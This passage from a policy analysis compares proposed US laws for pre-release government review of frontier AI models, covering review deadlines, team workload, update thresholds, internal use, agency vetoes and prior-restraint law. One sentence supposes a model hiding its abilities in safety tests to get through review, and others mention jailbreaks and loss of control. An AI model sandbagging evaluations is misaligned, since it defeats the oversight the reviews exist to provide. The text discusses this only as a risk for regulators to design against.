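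Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes furthest, though it is still a framework and has not been introduced as a bill. Developers would need federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, and would have to demonstrate in isolated government facilities that the systems are safe (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)).

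| Proposal | Strongest consequence before release | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | Advice that needs an answer | The developer publishes the findings and its response |
| **American AI Security Act** | Corrective order | The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Court order | A judge must find an imminent risk above the stated level of harm |
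| **Anthropic's framework** | Court order or agency veto | The agency must find one of four violations |
| **Senate negotiators' draft** | Agency veto | The developer can challenge the decision in federal court |
| **National AI Charter Act** | Agency veto | A high-risk system stays off the market until approved |

### When the deadline passes

A compulsory review needs a time limit, because otherwise officials could delay a model indefinitely without rejecting it. The law must also specify what happens if officials miss the limit. It can let the developer release the model (automatic permission), give officials a fixed extra period (a limited extension), or keep the model off the market until they finish the review (automatic refusal).

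OpenAI's blueprint would automatically let a developer deploy "without penalty" if CAISI ran late because it lacked staff or hardware. Khan objects that this rule would restrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests giving CAISI either a limited extension or enough money to keep up.

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA strong powers but limited time to use them. The agency would have 30 days to complete the required review and could take another 30. If it still hadn't finished, the developer could deploy.

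American drug law once worked in a similar way. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted to stop it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide. The drug stayed off the market largely because one FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence. The 60 days restarted each time she found the application incomplete, and doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects before it could go on sale in the United States. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and since then a new drug has needed the FDA's approval before it can be sold.

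Automatic permission also rewards a developer for answering questions slowly. Lawmakers can prevent this by starting the clock only when the submission is complete and stopping it while officials wait for a reply. They would then have to limit what officials may ask for, or an agency could keep stopping the clock with unnecessary questions.

Automatic refusal gives officials the opposite incentive. An agency that disliked a company could leave the company's model in the queue and never give a reason that a court could examine. Delays could also be unrelated to the model. The federal government shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the proposed review period. If reviewers were furloughed, automatic refusal would stop every covered release, while automatic permission could let every one through untested.

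Any deadline can also make reviewers rush. A 1992 law introduced target dates for FDA decisions, though a drug was not automatically approved if the agency missed its date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved just before their target dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, working to a deadline may make a review worse even when the reviewer meets it.

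### Four launches and two review teams

In September 2026, American developers launched or announced frontier models on the 1st, 3rd, 22nd and 30th. Suppose they had submitted one model for review on each of those dates. Each review occupies one team for 30 days, the legal deadline is 30 days after submission, and a team can start a new review the day it finishes the last.

| Model | Submitted | Finished with two teams | Finished with three teams |
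|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 September | 1 October (30 days) | 1 October (30 days) |
| **B** | 3 September | 3 October (30 days) | 3 October (30 days) |
| **C** | 22 September | 31 October (39 days) | 22 October (30 days) |
| **D** | 30 September | 2 November (33 days) | 31 October (31 days) |

With two teams, model C waits nine days for the first team and model D waits three days for the second, so both evaluations run past the limit. Under automatic permission, the developers could release C with nine days of testing left and D with three. Those last days might include the deepest tests, since evaluators usually begin with quick automated ones.

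A third team could start on C immediately, but D would still wait a day for the first team and finish a day late. The government would need a fourth team to finish all four reviews on time, or it could keep two teams and allow 40 days for a 30-day review.

With a 30-day extension, two teams would finish all four reviews within 60 days if they used the extra time only to clear the queue. If they spent the full 60 days testing A and B, they could not start on C until 31 October or on D until 2 November. Even if those reviews took only 30 days each, C would finish after 69 days and D after 63. An extension meant for difficult cases could therefore make the agency miss later deadlines.

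The problem would extend beyond a busy September. Five developers that each made four major releases a year would create 600 days of work for one team. Even with two teams, which have 730 days between them, at least 49% of the 20 submissions would arrive when both teams were busy if the timing were random. With three teams, at least 23% would arrive when all were busy, and with four, at least 8%. Releases probably cluster more than that, because developers respond to one another's launches.

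Officials could reduce the danger by running the automated tests, which take at most two weeks, on every model as soon as it arrived. The law could then allow an automatic extension only for models with worrying results and let the others be released on time. A model that hid its abilities in these tests would still get through, so officials would also need to fully review some of the apparently safe models.

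### When does an updated model need a new review?

Developers change models after release, and the American AI Security Act would require another review before they deploy a model with a "substantial modification". OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for such changes but doesn't propose any.

The threshold could affect the workload more than the deadline does. If each of the five developers also made ten smaller updates a year and all 50 needed a full review, the total would rise from 20 reviews to 70. That would take nearly six teams working continuously.

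Under Anthropic's framework, a developer must publish a new system card when a model is materially more capable than any it has deployed before, or when it releases a model of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. Lawmakers could adapt this rule for reviews.

A series of small improvements could escape such a rule. If each of ten updates raised a model's score on some test by 3%, the last version would score about 34% above the original. A review law could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that officials tested, rather than the last one the developer released.

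New tools, such as the ability to run code, should also count, even if the model's weights have not changed. A change that only strengthens a safeguard should be allowed immediately, with officials checking it afterwards, because a 30-day wait would leave a known weakness in place.

New evidence about a model can emerge after its release, even if the model has not changed, as when a user finds a new jailbreak. A law that let officials act only before a release would not cover such cases. Officials would need the power to reopen the review and restrict the model in the meantime, on the same grounds and with the same right of appeal as for a new release.

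### Use inside the company

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it. A ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed days before the Kill Switch bill appeared, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

If a review delayed a release by 39 days, the developer could still use the model for its own work during those days. A veto would keep customers from using the model, but the developer might still be able to use it to build the next, more capable one.

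Anthropic's June framework would make developers cover risks from internal use in their six-monthly reports. These reports would inform officials, but a model could be in internal use for months before appearing in one. Amodei's November outline goes further by proposing risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. It also suggests that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

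Lawmakers would have to decide when internal use begins. Developers test unfinished versions throughout training, and a 30-day review of each would halt the work. A law could instead require notice before a model first gets broad access to a company's code or computing systems. Embedded evaluators could then watch how the company used it, and officials could keep an emergency power to use if control was failing.

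### Should an agency have a veto?

The main argument for a veto is that some harms can't be repaired. Khan points out that a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack or a loss of control. A later order can't retrieve published weights either.

Suppose holding a model back for a month would cost the developer and its customers $500m, and a disaster would cost $100bn. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of the disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points. For the most severe harms, even a fairly small risk could therefore justify a veto. But evaluators often can't tell a 0.5% risk from one ten times smaller, so officials would be using the veto on uncertain evidence.

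Delaying a release can also make people less safe. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and a veto keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers. Officials could reduce this harm by allowing a limited release to trusted defenders while the review continues.

Opponents also fear that politicians would use a veto to punish companies they dislike, and the White House's decisions in June 2026 gave them reason to. But those decisions also show that an administration can stop a model without a special AI law. If Congress refuses to create a veto, officials can still use export controls and other powers that have fewer safeguards. Anthropic's draft tries to prevent this by barring other agencies from suspending a model. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but in an emergency the government could act only through one department and one court.

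A third objection is that small companies can't afford a review. An established developer can earn money from its existing products while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier. Axios expected Anthropic's proposals to bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The danger is smaller if the law covers only the largest developers, as Anthropic proposes, and if the government pays for the tests. But an exempt small company could one day build a dangerous model cheaply.

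Anthropic proposes three safeguards against misuse of the power. The first would let an agency act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to invent a reason for blocking a disfavoured company. But if the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger, an agency with secret intelligence about it might be unable to act. Congress could add a narrow ground for such cases and require officials to show the evidence to a judge in private.

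Equal treatment would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A developer could then ask why officials had stopped its model but not a rival's. To answer, the agency would need comparable tests of both models. It would also have to publish at least a summary of its reasons so that outsiders could check the decision.

The last safeguard is a fast appeal. If danger were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This reduces the difference between a veto and a court order, because officials could act on the first day but would soon have to convince a judge. Without a firm date for the ruling, a temporary measure could easily outlast the model's commercial life.

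These safeguards make a limited veto easier to defend, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. They work less well when the agency lacks skilled staff, who may then run poor tests that a fair procedure cannot correct. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could start with lighter powers and reconsider them as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced.

### Is a review before release censorship?

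American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that a model is a form of expression, or produces expression, and that a compulsory review before release is therefore unconstitutional. Khan sees a real advantage in OpenAI's blueprint because it puts no "single government censor" between a company and a release.

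Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later another appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. In May 2025 the judge in the Character.AI case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

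A government that tests whether a model can break into a power network can rely on the DVD case. Its legal position would be much weaker if it blocked a model for its political opinions, as China's content rules allow. Tests for biological weapons fall in between, because the danger may lie in the information the model gives. A law would be safer if it named the dangerous abilities and barred officials from considering a model's political views.

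Developers that publish weights may have a stronger claim than those that sell access to a service. Publishing a file that researchers can study resembles other kinds of publication, while running a service looks more like operating a machine. But review before release also matters most when the weights will be published.

Courts have occasionally allowed prior restraint on weapons information. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. An order blocking an AI model's release could fail in the same way if a rival developer had already released an equally capable model.

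If a court did treat a model as speech, whether it upheld a government review could depend on the review's procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films before anyone could show them. It said that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor must also prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Later decisions relaxed these requirements for permit systems that don't consider content.

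Automatic refusal would be hard to square with the film rules, because a developer could wait indefinitely for a decision. A review limited to 30 days, with one short extension for stated reasons, would come much closer to meeting those rules. Officials would then have to allow the release or ask a judge to stop it, and the judge would also need a deadline.
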